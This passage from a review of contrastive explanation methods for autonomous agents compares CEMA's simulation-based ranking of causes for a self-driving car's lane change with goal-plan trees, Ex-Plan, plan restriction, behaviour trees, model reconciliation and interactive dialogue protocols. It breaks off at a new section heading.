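The obvious fix is to discard the ten runs in which the car stops, and Miller's paper contains a justification for it. Lipton had remarked that explaining P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two had to happen. Miller turns this remark into a theorem. If we restrict a model so that exactly one of the fact and the foil occurs, the ordinary causes of the fact in the restricted model are the same as its contrastive causes in the full model. Discarding the runs with neither action imposes that restriction on the simulated data.

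Comparing the fact with the foil also means discarding runs that contain both. Miller requires the two to be incompatible, but passengers won't always ask about incompatible ones. Someone may ask "why change lanes rather than slow down?" when the car could do both. The groups should then be the runs where it changed lanes without slowing down and the runs where it slowed down without changing lanes.

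When a foil is rare, CEMA has few runs to compare. To answer "Why change lanes rather than stop?", it would compare 50 runs with 10, and a less likely foil might appear only once or twice. CEMA could simulate more runs, or it could make the self-driving car carry out the foil, much as Krarup and colleagues make a planner include the foil in its plan.

Forcing the foil also helps the system work out the car's aims. In the example, vehicle 1 brakes in only 8 of the 40 runs where the car goes straight. Suppose going straight takes 15 seconds when vehicle 1 doesn't brake and 25 seconds when it does. The average is then the 17 seconds in the table, but it mostly reflects runs in which vehicle 1 didn't brake. On the actual drive vehicle 1 did brake, so going straight would have taken about 25 seconds. If the lane change takes 12 seconds either way, it saved 13 seconds rather than the 5 seconds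 implied by the average.

To measure this, the system would simulate the fact and the foil in the same traffic and take the difference. That would not work for mechanistic causes, because a comparison in which vehicle 1 always brakes can't show whether its braking mattered. The system therefore has to keep the traffic the same when it measures the benefit of an action, and vary the traffic when it looks for what prompted the action.

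### Where to cut the list

Even the right comparison usually leaves more differences than a person wants to hear. In Miller's example, bees and flies differ in their wings and in whether they have a stinger, and his definition of an explanation includes both. Yet when he argues for Lipton's view, he accepts the wings alone as a good answer.

The simplest rule is to cite only the top-ranked cause. This keeps answers short but ignores how close the other causes are in weight. If the top cause has a weight of 3.6, a cause with a weight of 3.5 is left out just like one with a weight of 0.2. The rule can also omit half of an explanation that needs two causes, as in Konuk and colleagues' work on combinations. Citing the top three causes is not obviously better, since all three could describe the same event, such as vehicle 1 decelerating, turning right and being slower than the self-driving car.

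CEMA does not fix the number of causes in an answer. The sample conversation about the lane-change scene gives one cause at a time, but Gyevnar and colleagues computed the first three answers from a single query and, according to an earlier version of the paper, divided the resulting sentences among the passenger's questions by hand. The passenger hears the top-ranked aim first and the mechanistic causes only after asking for more.

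For aims, the size of the rewards can determine the cut. Reinforcement learning is a way of training agents by trial and error to earn reward, and the resulting policy usually judges an action by a single number, the total reward it can expect afterwards. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate expected total for each component of the reward. The difference between the fact and the foil is then a list of advantages and disadvantages. Suppose the list is

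+6, +3, +1, −4, −1

The fact is better by 5 points overall. Their minimal sufficient explanation cites the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5, so the +6 outweighs them alone, and the explanation can omit the +3 and the +1. If the largest advantage were +4 instead, the explanation would need the +3 as well.

The length of the answer thus depends on how close the decision was, which seems right. CEMA could apply the same rule to its reward differences after multiplying each by the planner's weight for that component. The rule would also expose some errors. If the advantages never outweigh the disadvantages, the foil scores better in the simulations, and something is wrong with either the simulations or the decision.

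Rewards don't help with mechanistic causes, but Miller's test suggests a similar rule, which is to cite the fewest features whose change would turn the fact into the foil. In the example, excluding runs where the car stops, the car changes lanes in 85% of runs where vehicle 1 brakes (45 of 53) and in 14% of runs where vehicle 1 doesn't brake (5 of 37). Switching off that one feature makes going straight more likely than changing lanes, so the system can cite it alone, although these are still only correlations.

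A listener's knowledge can shorten the list further. Halpern and Pearl represent this knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation has to rule some of them out. Miller applies this to contrastive explanations. Suppose a planner chose an action that serves one goal over an action that serves another. The complete contrast is that the first goal was active and the second was not. If the listener already knows that the first goal was active, the explanation only has to add that the second was not.

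Sometimes the user already knows the facts an explanation would cite. A passenger may have seen that vehicle 1 was braking and that the left lane was free, and still wonder why the car didn't just slow down. In Miller's broader definition, the explanation can then supply a part of the model that the passenger lacks, in this case the rule that the car overtakes whenever it can. CEMA has no such explicit rule to cite, but "changing lanes decreases the time to reach the goal" serves much the same purpose.

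### Chains of causes

A ranking doesn't show how its causes are connected. In the sample conversation, the passenger asks why vehicle 1 will be slower and is told that it is decelerating and turning right. These answers come from a single query about the lane change, for which CEMA ranked "slower", "decelerates" and "turns right" as causes. CEMA never tested whether decelerating or turning right makes vehicle 1 slower, though this is obviously true of cars. It could test this with a second query in which y indicates whether vehicle 1 is slower.

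Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, start with a model that already contains the causal connections. Gyevnar and colleagues credit them with the first causal approach to explaining reinforcement learning agents. Their action influence model is a structural causal model whose arrows are labelled with actions, so it represents how each action changes the situation and how those changes lead to reward. For the lane change, the chain might be that the car moves left, keeps its speed, reaches the junction sooner and so arrives sooner.

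Reciting the whole chain would be tedious, so the "minimally complete explanation" of Madumal and colleagues keeps only the beginning and the end. This might give "changing lanes lets me keep my speed, so we arrive sooner". For a "why not" question, they compare the chain for the fact with the chain for the foil and cite the variables that differ. The minimally complete explanation omits causes based on their position in the chain, whereas the minimal sufficient explanation omits them based on their amount of reward. A system could use both, choosing the aim by its amount of reward and then keeping only the ends of the chain that leads to it.

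The drawback is that someone has to draw the causal graph, which Gyevnar and colleagues wanted to avoid for traffic. Other researchers approximate a learned policy with a decision tree or a short, readable program, but Gyevnar and colleagues warn that such a substitute may miss the real causes of a decision. Reward decomposition avoids that problem because the agent uses the separate reward totals to choose its actions. However, it explains only what the agent expected to gain, not what in the situation led it to expect this.

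### From features to sentences

CEMA writes its answers with SimpleNLG, a program that builds grammatical English sentences from specified parts, such as subject, verb and object. Gyevnar and colleagues chose it over a neural text generator because they lacked annotated examples to train one.

Most of the wording comes from the features. Each feature has a fixed description, such as "decelerates" or "slower than ego", and the vehicle it belongs to becomes the subject, as in "vehicle 1 is slower than us". The tense comes from the query, and the sign of a reward difference determines whether the verb is "increases" or "decreases".

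This method prevents the sentence from including causes that aren't in the ranking, but it also leaves out how large each effect was. A saving of 9.6 seconds, 5 seconds or 0.3 seconds produces the same sentence, so a passenger could not tell that CEMA had compared the wrong runs, though an engineer who looked at the numbers might.

Sentences like "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" also give only the first half of the contrast. Miller's explanations are pairs, so "four wings instead of two" gives both what the program found and what would have made the insect a fly. A template could include the foil and the size of the difference: "Changing lanes is about 13 seconds quicker than going straight, because vehicle 1 is braking instead of keeping its speed."

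## How are contrastive answers built when the agent's reasoning is readable?

CEMA has to estimate why the self-driving car changed lanes because the car's planner doesn't store its reasons in a readable form. Other agents are easier to read because their designers wrote the goals, conditions and rules by hand, or gave a planner an explicit model of the task. For these agents, an explainer can work out directly what separates the fact from the foil.

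### Belief-desire-intention agents

Researchers call a belief-desire-intention agent's tree of plans a goal-plan tree. Its leaves are actions, and all its other nodes are goals. Each action has a precondition that must hold before it and a postcondition that holds after it. Where the agent must choose between branches, each branch can have a condition, such as Ann being in her office.

Winikoff builds explanations from three kinds of factor, which the psychologist Bertram Malle found in people's explanations of their own choices:

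- A desire is a goal that the action served. The method takes these from the nodes above the action but skips nodes where the agent only chose a branch, since "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- A belief is a condition that made the action possible, or one whose failure ruled out another branch.
- A valuing is a preference for the chosen branch over another that was also available.

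The method then uses the contrastive question to filter this list. It finds the lowest node above both the fact and the foil, where the two courses of action split. Goals and conditions at that node or higher apply to both, so it removes them, along with the reasons for any choice made higher up. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that a user surprised by an earlier action would have asked about that one.

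In the coffee example, the question was why the agent got its own staff card instead of a colleague's. The two courses split at the goal of getting a card, so the filter keeps only two of the six reasons:

| Reason | Kind | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Desire | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No | This is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
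| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No | It concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No | It concerns the same earlier choice |
| It has its own card | Belief | Yes | Only this option needs it |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes | It decides between the two |

The filter works less well when the courses split near the top of the tree. If the user asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the split is at the choice of where to get coffee, and the rules keep all six reasons. One of them is Ann's absence, which explains why the agent didn't go to her office but not why it didn't go to the shop. Lipton's Difference Condition would exclude it. A stricter filter could keep only the reasons for rejecting the branch that contains the foil. The published rules do some of this, but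 only for choices where the agent tries the branches in a fixed order.

Valuings also need some caution because the method infers them. When the agent chooses one available branch over another, the explanation reports a preference, which would be wrong if the agent picks at random among the available branches.

To measure how much the filter shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five branches per goal. He based these sizes on an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action and every valid foil, he compared the number of factors in the full and contrastive explanations. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length even as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees,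 an elevator controller and a logistics application.

A filter can only shorten a list, so the important result is that the length levels off. But every question in this test stated a foil, and without one the filter can fail to shorten the list, as in the coffee example.

### Finding when the foil became impossible

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, work from a log of what the agent did instead of a tree. Their method is for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each plan has a trigger, a set of conditions and a body of steps. In their main example, a household robot's owner asks for a beer. The robot believes that there is one in the fridge and goes to get it. On arrival it finds none and orders five online. The owner asks why it ordered beer rather than getting one from the fridge, and Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

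1. It finds the plan that produced the order. This plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and no beer is available there.
2. It finds a plan whose body includes getting a beer. This one applies when the robot is at the fridge, a beer is available and the robot isn't already holding one. If several plans include the foil, Ex-Plan takes the one whose trigger and conditions overlap most with those of the real plan.
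3. It lists what the foil plan requires and the real plan does not.
4. For each item on this list, it searches the log backwards from the moment the robot selected the real plan, looking for the last event that made the condition false.

The search finds the moment when the robot stopped believing that a beer was available. Strictly, the third step should also list "not already holding a beer", which Davies and Esfandiari leave out. The omission is harmless because that condition was true, so the fourth step would find no event that made it false.

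Davies and Esfandiari conclude that Winikoff's method would also narrow its answer to the missing beer. Ex-Plan's answer adds when and how the robot found out the beer was missing, which may help an owner who remembers putting one in the fridge.

Sometimes the event Ex-Plan finds is too close to the decision to explain much. In another example, a self-driving car turns left at an intersection rather than right, and the event found is the car dropping its belief that the route goes right. The passenger would learn more from what happened just before, when the car received a report of heavy traffic to the right. Ex-Plan can go back further only if the log links the change of belief to the plan that caused it.

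The method also works only if the foil was impossible. If both plans could have run, no condition was missing, and the explanation depends on how the agent's software chooses between available plans. Ex-Plan cannot recover how that choice was made unless the log records it. It can also miss a belief that the agent derives from a rule, because many systems don't log derived beliefs. Davies and Esfandiari demonstrate the method on three small scenarios, so it is unclear how well it works on a large agent's log.

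### Planners

A planner works out a whole course of action in advance. Its model contains the objects involved, the starting situation, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and usually a measure of cost, such as the total time. Krarup and colleagues don't look for reasons inside the planner. They make it solve the problem again with the foil built in:

1. Turn the question into a constraint on plans, written φ.
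2. Add φ to the model, so that every plan for the new model is a plan for the old one that also satisfies φ.
3. Run the same planner on the new model.
4. Show the user how the new plan differs from the original.

The second step is to write the constraint in PDDL 2.1, a standard language for planning problems that involve time and numbers. In principle, any planner that supports the language can therefore answer the question without being modified.

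One of their examples is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Jerry and Tom. The robots have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. In the fastest plan, which takes about 20 units of time, Jerry carries the first pallet past shelves 4 and 5. If the user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5, the constraint is that the plan must not include this move.

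Jerry's original route takes 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 units. The only other way round the ring takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, so if Jerry still carries the pallet, the journey will be 7 units longer. The new plan as a whole can't be faster than the original, which was the fastest possible. The explanation is the difference between the two plans, such as a later finish.

This resembles the aims in CEMA's explanations, since both compare what the fact and the foil achieve. It doesn't identify a mechanistic cause. The user has to notice that the new plan sends Jerry the long way round, and may have to separate this from incidental changes to Tom's movements.

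The comparison also does not describe how the planner reached its decision, as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge. The planner may never have considered the foil before the user asked about it. The user learns only whether the foil would have been worse according to the model.

Even that depends on how good the new plan is. Many planners stop at a valid plan without looking for the best one, and a poor plan for the foil makes the original look better than it is. The tool in Sarwar's thesis therefore changes the model and replans several times to find the best plan it can for the foil. If that plan is better than the original, the user's suggestion was an improvement.

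Penalties tied to named rules can make the comparison easier to understand. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* describes a program that schedules hospital nurses and incurs a penalty whenever it breaks a rule. Separating a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. Suppose a nurse asks why she has to work a night shift that needs three people and would have only two without her. Leaving her off would add 6 points, and the program can explain the assignment by naming the rule it would otherwise have broken, the one against understaffing a shift.

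### When no plan contains the foil

Sometimes the constraint makes the problem impossible. In the warehouse, a robot can unload a pallet only onto a shelf that a robot has already set up, and the goal requires a pallet on shelf 6. If the user asks why a robot sets up shelf 6 rather than leaving it alone, no plan can both leave the shelf alone and reach the goal. This is a stronger answer than any comparison of costs, because the robots had no alternative.

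But a planner that returns nothing may have run out of time or memory, so its failure doesn't prove that no plan exists. Planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan. An explainer that treats every failure as proof would sometimes tell users that a feasible alternative was impossible.

Sarwar's solution is bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether any course of action within a set limit can reach the goal. The thesis applies it to hybrid systems, such as a car that chooses when to brake and then slows down gradually. A negative result rules out only plans within the limit, so the explanation should state the limit.

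The user may then ask why no plan exists. One approach in the thesis identifies waypoints that any solution would have to pass through. These waypoints divide the task into smaller problems, and reachability analysis of those problems can help locate the obstacle. Another approach, model reconciliation, corrects the user's understanding of the task.

### Behaviour trees

Many robots and computer-game characters choose actions with a behaviour tree. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick passes from the root down through the branches. The leaves of the tree check conditions or carry out actions, and each returns success, failure or running. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and stops if one fails. A fallback node runs its branches in the same order until one succeeds.

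Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn a robot's behaviour tree into a causal model. The model has variables for whether each node ran, what status it returned, and the decision made at each action node. It also includes the facts the robot tracks, with a new copy of a fact for each time it might change, so that causes always come before effects. Much of the model follows from the tree's structure, but the designers must specify which facts each leaf reads and changes, which actions it can choose, and how the facts affect one another.

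When the user asks a contrastive question, the method restores the recorded situation and changes one earlier variable at a time. If a change makes the foil happen, the variable's actual value becomes a reason. If no single change is enough, the method tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

In the paper's example, a robot runs a memory exercise. It shows a user a series of symbols, the user repeats them incorrectly, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it ended the task rather than repeating the sequence. The answer gives a reason, that the user's frustration was 0.8, and a counterfactual condition, that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. CEMA's templates give only the reason. With the condition, the caregiver can also see how close the robot was to repeating the sequence, although the precision depends on how finely the search divides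 the frustration scale.

Because each change has to produce the particular foil, the foil affects which reasons the search finds, as in Miller's definition.

The method avoids one of CEMA's problems with chance events because it replays the actual situation with everything else unchanged. It can do this only by assuming the robot and its surroundings are deterministic. Love and colleagues say this assumption is probably their biggest limitation.

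They tested the method by changing one fact at the start of a run, asking about the first difference in behaviour, and checking whether the explanations included that fact. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes affected the behaviour, and the explanations included the changed fact in all 687 cases. They also included it in all 196 usable runs of the memory exercise, which had a tree of 33 nodes and a model that tracked 26 facts.

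This success is to be expected if the program works and the model is right, because the search tries every single change and changing the fact back restores the original behaviour. The model also used the same rules as the simulation, and a real person's frustration would be hard to model that exactly. The test counted a success if the changed fact appeared anywhere among the explanations. In the memory exercise there were about ten explanations on average and sometimes as many as 37, in no order of importance. Some reasons can be trivial, such as a node having run because the node above it ran.

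Still, the task isn't easy for every method. Love and colleagues gave two small language models, phi4 and DeepSeek-R1 32B, the same information about the memory exercise. At best, the models' explanations included the changed fact 53% of the time. They also often cited variables that didn't exist. Newer models may do better.

### Comparison with ranking by simulation

The methods differ from CEMA, and from one another, in what they need and what they provide:

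| Method | What the explainer must have | How it selects causes | What the answer reflects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | The tree, the actions taken and which conditions held | Filters them | The agent's plans and conditions, with inferred preferences | Looking through the tree |
| Ex-Plan | The plans and a detailed log | Filters them | Recorded changes of belief | Searching the log |
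| Plan restriction | The planner and its model | Leaves this to the user | The consequences of the foil in the model | At least one new planning run per question |
| Behaviour tree | The tree, what its leaves read and change, and a model of the surroundings | Keeps the smallest changes, unranked | The recorded decision, if the model is right | Up to 1.3 seconds in the tests, but more if it must try combinations |
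| CEMA | A forward simulator, features and separate rewards | Ranks them | Patterns across simulated runs | About 100 simulated runs per ranking |

The first two methods are more faithful because they cite conditions the agent's program actually uses. Vehicle 2's braking, which merely accompanies vehicle 1's, could appear in the explanation only if a plan mentioned it. But the answer covers only what the agent believes. If a faulty camera misses a beer at the back of the fridge, "no beer was available" correctly explains the order but misinforms the owner about the fridge. A learned vision system would have no readable rule to explain the mistake.

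CEMA requires less knowledge of how the agent decides. It can treat the planner as a black box if the simulator reproduces the planner's behaviour well. However, correlated features and limited samples can cause statistical errors in its answers.

None of the other methods ranks causes by importance. Ranking matters little when a filter leaves two reasons, but it matters when a search returns 37. Love and colleagues suggest keeping only the more plausible changes, or only the facts for which every change would produce the foil. One could also run a search like theirs first, then score the remaining reasons as CEMA does, by how strongly each is associated with the decision across many simulated sessions. The search would exclude facts that made no difference on this occasion, and the scores would rank the rest.

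Plan restriction is probably the most useful of these methods for explaining the lane change. IGP2 has readable goals and manoeuvres, but it chose the lane change by simulating many possible futures, so there may be no written rule to cite, such as "overtake if the car ahead is slower". An explainer could make IGP2 plan again with the car staying in its lane, which would measure the time saved by changing lanes but not show what prompted the change.

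## How does a loop of questions make explanations relevant and intelligible?

CEMA uses an interaction loop in which the user asks a question, CEMA ranks the causes and generates an explanation, and the user can ask again. A passenger who learns how many seconds the lane change saved can then ask what made the right lane slow. If the explanation mentions a braking car but doesn't make clear why its speed mattered, the passenger can ask about that too.

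### Two conversations about one lane change

Gyevnar and colleagues published two conversations about the lane change. In the first, the passenger sees on the display that the car plans to move left and finds this strange. The passenger's first three questions lead from the aim (a shorter time to the goal) to the mechanism behind it (vehicle 1 will be slower) and then to a cause of the slowing (vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right).

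The passenger's fourth question is what would have happened if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes earlier. It needs a new query because it changes the past. The answer is that the ego car would have gone straight, so the passenger can tell that the cut-in mattered too. CEMA had already ranked the cut-in among the causes, but this passenger learned about it only because they thought to ask.

The second conversation takes place during the lane change. The passenger asks why the car isn't going straight, and CEMA answers that this would take longer because vehicle 1 is slowing down. When the passenger asks "Any other reasons?", CEMA gives the next cause in the ranking, which is that vehicle 1 is slower than the ego car. Finally, the passenger asks what the car will do next, and CEMA says it will go straight and accelerate, without citing a cause.

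"It is slower than us" is hardly another reason, because vehicle 1 is slower as a result of slowing down. Someone who asks for other reasons probably wants an independent one. CEMA could look for one by keeping only the runs in which the first reason held and ranking the causes again. In the earlier example, vehicle 1 brakes in 60 runs, and the ego car changes lanes in 54 of them. If vehicle 1 is slower than the ego car in all 60, relative speed cannot distinguish the 54 from the other six, so it drops out of the ranking. If the designers had also added a feature for whether the left lane is free, and the lane was free in 51 of the 54 runs but in only one of the other six, the free lane would be the second reason.

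A conversation about another scene better shows how a follow-up question can lead to a relevant answer. The ego car has turned right at a junction without giving way, and the passenger thinks this could have been dangerous. CEMA first explains that stopping would have increased the time to the goal, which does not address the danger. The passenger asks whether the car could have caused a collision, hears that no collision would have occurred, and asks how the car knew. CEMA answers that vehicle 1 was turning left and had stopped. The planner's rewards put time first, but the passenger cared about avoiding a collision and had to ask about it.

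### What the researchers did by hand

Gyevnar and colleagues wrote the questions in these conversations without any passenger taking part, and put them in an order that a real conversation might follow. CEMA produced the answers, but every question is one it can answer. Gyevnar and colleagues say CEMA is not a full dialogue system and does not track the state of a conversation.

Tracking would matter even in exchanges this short. When the passenger asks, "What if it hadn't changed lanes before?", "it" refers to vehicle 1, and whoever coded the query had to know that. A program might interpret "it" as the ego car, and the passenger would have no way to notice the mistake because the reply, "We would have gone straight", would sound just as sensible. Similarly, "What will you do after this?" became a query about a moment 1.25 seconds later, although the question contains no number.

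CEMA also has no user model, meaning a record or estimate of what the user knows, expects or wants to know. It would give the same first answer to a driving instructor and a child. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) sets the goal of a conversation that keeps such a model up to date, but says his work so far has mostly addressed finding causes. He suggests giving a language model a structured description of the scene, adding each cause CEMA extracts during the conversation, and asking users to rate their trust in the system. The language model would then assess whether they still need an explanation, and of what. This would record what the system has told the user, which is easier to know than what the user has understood.

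### What a follow-up can change

A passenger who finds an answer unhelpful may want a different contrast, different causes or different words, and each calls for a different repair.

If the passenger says, "I meant, why not wait behind it?", the system has explained the wrong contrast. CEMA could rank the causes again, using only the runs in which the car changed lanes or stayed behind vehicle 1.

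If the contrast was right but the passenger already knew the cause, the system needs to move to another cause, which it can do by treating the first as given, as with the free lane above.

The passenger may also accept the cause but not understand its description. "Vehicle 1 exits right" uses the name of one of IGP2's macro actions, while "vehicle 1 is braking to turn at the junction" describes what a passenger can see. CEMA could compute coarser or finer features from the same runs and fit the regression again. For planners, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) suggests explaining a simplified version of the problem, which might leave out details or cover only part of the task.

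The difficulty is knowing which repair the passenger wants. "I don't get it" could call for any of the three.

### A protocol from recorded conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people do this in practice. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from interviews by journalists, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer threads on Reddit and transcripts of the US Supreme Court. They labelled each stretch of text by its function, such as asking a why-question, explaining, acknowledging or objecting, then worked out which labels tended to follow which.

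The result is a dialogue game, a set of rules for which moves each side may make. A formal dialogue game has four parts:

- the permitted moves,
- rules for which move may follow which,
- rules for when the dialogue may end, and
- rules for what each side commits itself to by making a move.

After an opening question, the explainer may explain or ask for clarification. The listener may then acknowledge the explanation, object to it, or ask a follow-up question, which leads to further explanation. An objection starts a smaller dialogue inside the first one, where the two sides can accept an argument, counter it or explain further before they return to the original topic. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

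Madumal and colleagues left out the fourth part because they could not observe commitments in their transcripts. This is a significant gap for a system meant to fit its answers to a user, since a list of what each side has accepted would start a user model. The protocol also has no stage for checking whether the explanation worked, although an earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton had one. Most types of dialogue usually ended with an explanation rather than an acknowledgement, so a system cannot take silence as a sign of success or failure.

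They tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. An assistant used the opponent's moves and eye movements to predict their plans, and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one exchange, the assistant said the opponent was trying to build from Pittsburgh to Houston, because they kept looking at that path. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The assistant agreed, noted that the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and predicted a new route.

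Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because players made moves in parallel, for example objecting before the assistant had answered their last question. But a hidden person followed the protocol to write the assistant's messages, so that half of each conversation was almost certain to fit. The test shows that the players' moves mostly stayed within the rules. It did not measure whether the conversations improved the players' understanding.

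The rules are based on 398 dialogues from only 20 transcripts, and 145 of those dialogues are from the Supreme Court, where lawyers expect judges to challenge them. The conversations between people and chatbots contained hardly any arguing, so the rules for objections are based mainly on how people talk to one another. Still, the El Paso exchange suggests that users will object to a machine when they have a reason to.

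Compared with this protocol, CEMA lacks two useful moves, asking for clarification ("rather than what?") and responding to an objection. Suppose the passenger hears that vehicle 1 is slower and replies, "But it just overtook us!" The passenger is right about the past, and CEMA's ranking for the earlier slice reflects this. A system that recognised the objection could accept it and add that vehicle 1 has since begun to brake.

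### Correcting what the user believes

Sometimes an agent's decision is surprising because the user has a false belief about the agent or its surroundings. Model reconciliation searches for the beliefs to correct. It uses two planning models, the agent's own and an estimate of what the user thinks that model is. The agent's plan is the best one in its own model but not in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that satisfies

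cost of the agent's plan = lowest cost of any plan,

with both costs calculated in the corrected model. Once users have these corrections, they should no longer be able to think of a better plan.

The example that Sreedharan and colleagues give is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another location, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user does not know three things: that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To this user, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Several explanations are possible:

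| Type of explanation | What the robot tells the user | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Everything the user's model gets wrong | 3 |
| Plan patch | Everything it gets wrong about the actions in the plan | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Moving requires a tucked arm | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it | 2 |

The minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan look optimal, but the plan may stop looking optimal when the user learns more. If the user finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that will still hold whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. Here it requires one more fact, which seems worthwhile if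 the user will work with the robot again, though a passenger taking one ride may be better off with the shorter explanation.

To find the minimally complete explanation, the system starts from the user's model, makes one correction at a time and works out the best plan after each. It stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is optimal. This can take a long time, since 20 differences between the user's model and the agent's allow more than a million combinations of corrections. The system can save time by starting with corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or the plan the user expected.

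Users can also shorten the explanation by naming a foil. Suppose a passenger doesn't know that vehicle 1 will brake, or that roadworks have closed part of a side street:

| Option | Time the passenger expects | Time the car expects |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 12 s | 12 s |
| Go straight | 11 s | 25 s |
| Take the side street | 10 s | 30 s |

To show that the lane change is the best option overall, the car has to correct both beliefs. If the passenger asks only "why not go straight?", the car can explain just the braking, because it only has to show that the lane change is better than that foil. The passenger can then ask about the side street and hear about the roadworks. Sreedharan and colleagues describe such explanations as a multi-step process in which the user may raise new foils after each answer.

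In one study, people judged the plans of a simulated robot moving through a building. They could request explanations that filled in details missing from their floor map. Most participants correctly judged whether the plans were valid and optimal, and most found the explanations easy to understand. In another study, participants had to explain plans to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When the researchers asked them to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete.

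These studies suit the method well because a map makes clear what someone doesn't know. But a car would have to infer a passenger's false beliefs or assume those of a typical passenger. The method also assumes that users plan perfectly. Someone can have all the right facts and still not work out that overtaking is quicker, and no correction to their model will help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the agent could walk the user through both its own plan and the one the user had in mind.

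### Planning what to say next

Model reconciliation identifies what the user needs to be told, but not whether the user has understood it. Amelie Robrecht and Stefan Kopp's SNAPE treats explaining as a planning problem, in which the explainer chooses each statement based on its current estimate of what the listener understands. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) develops this approach with "partner models", which are user models that change during a conversation.

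A simplified example shows how such planning can work. Suppose the system has said that vehicle 1 is braking and thinks there is a 50% chance that the passenger has understood. It expects a passenger who understood to say "okay" 90% of the time, and one who didn't to say it 40% of the time, out of politeness. If the passenger says "okay", Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

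If the passenger looks puzzled instead, the probability that they have understood falls to about 0.14.

The system can now move on to the next fact or say more about the braking. Suppose the next fact is worth 10 points if the passenger has understood the braking and nothing otherwise. Saying more raises the chance of understanding to 90% but subtracts 3 points for trying the passenger's patience, so it is worth 9 − 3 = 6. Moving on is worth 6.9 after an "okay" and 1.4 after a puzzled look, so the system should move on in the first case and say more in the second. If the passenger says nothing, moving on is worth 5, so the system should say more. But if this passenger has seemed impatient, so that saying more subtracts 5 points, it is worth only 4, and the system should move on.

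A full planner would look several statements ahead, since one fact may make the next easier to follow. It would also have to replan whenever its model of the listener changed. The approach is weakest in its numerical estimates. A system that misjudges how often polite passengers say "okay" will move on before they understand, without detecting the problem. SNAPE also does not determine why an agent acted as it did, so something like CEMA's ranking would still have to supply the facts about the lane change.

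### Letting users say what is relevant

Asking people is a more direct way to learn what they find relevant. *Selective Explanations* (2023) proposes collecting people's input on a small set of examples, then using it to show only the parts of a model's reasoning that match the recipient's preferences. In the first of two experiments, participants provided the input themselves, either by critiquing explanations or in an open-ended form. In the second, a panel of similar users provided it.

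The selective explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance on the AI, improving the decisions people made with its help, and improving their opinions of the system. However, the researchers attribute some of these benefits to the chance to give one's own input rather than to the filter. The experiments studied people who make decisions with help from an AI model, and passengers watching an agent decide may respond differently.

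CEMA could use the same idea by multiplying each cause's weight by a relevance rating from past passengers. If they rate braking at 0.9 and relative speed at 0.5, braking's weight drops from 3.6 to 3.24 and relative speed's from 3.8 to 1.9, so the answer would mention braking first. Using past passengers' ratings is more practical than asking each new passenger, who won't want to review sample explanations before a short ride, but new passengers would miss whatever people gain from contributing.

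People may benefit from contributing to an explanation, which fits Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues' view that explainer and listener build it together. On this view, the listener does more than help the explainer choose a ready-made answer. In the *Ticket to Ride* exchange, for example, the final account of the opponent's plan combines the player's idea (El Paso) with the assistant's evidence for it (the opponent's gaze). CEMA's conversations are less collaborative, because the passenger chooses which causes to hear about but can't add to them.

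Neither the game nor the experiments on selective explanations directly tested this view. A direct test could let some passengers ask follow-up questions and give others a transcript of the same answers to read. If both groups understood the lane change equally well, the value of the loop would lie in the content it selects. If the passengers who asked questions understood it better, that would suggest that taking part in the loop itself improves understanding.

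### When a fitting answer hides the cause

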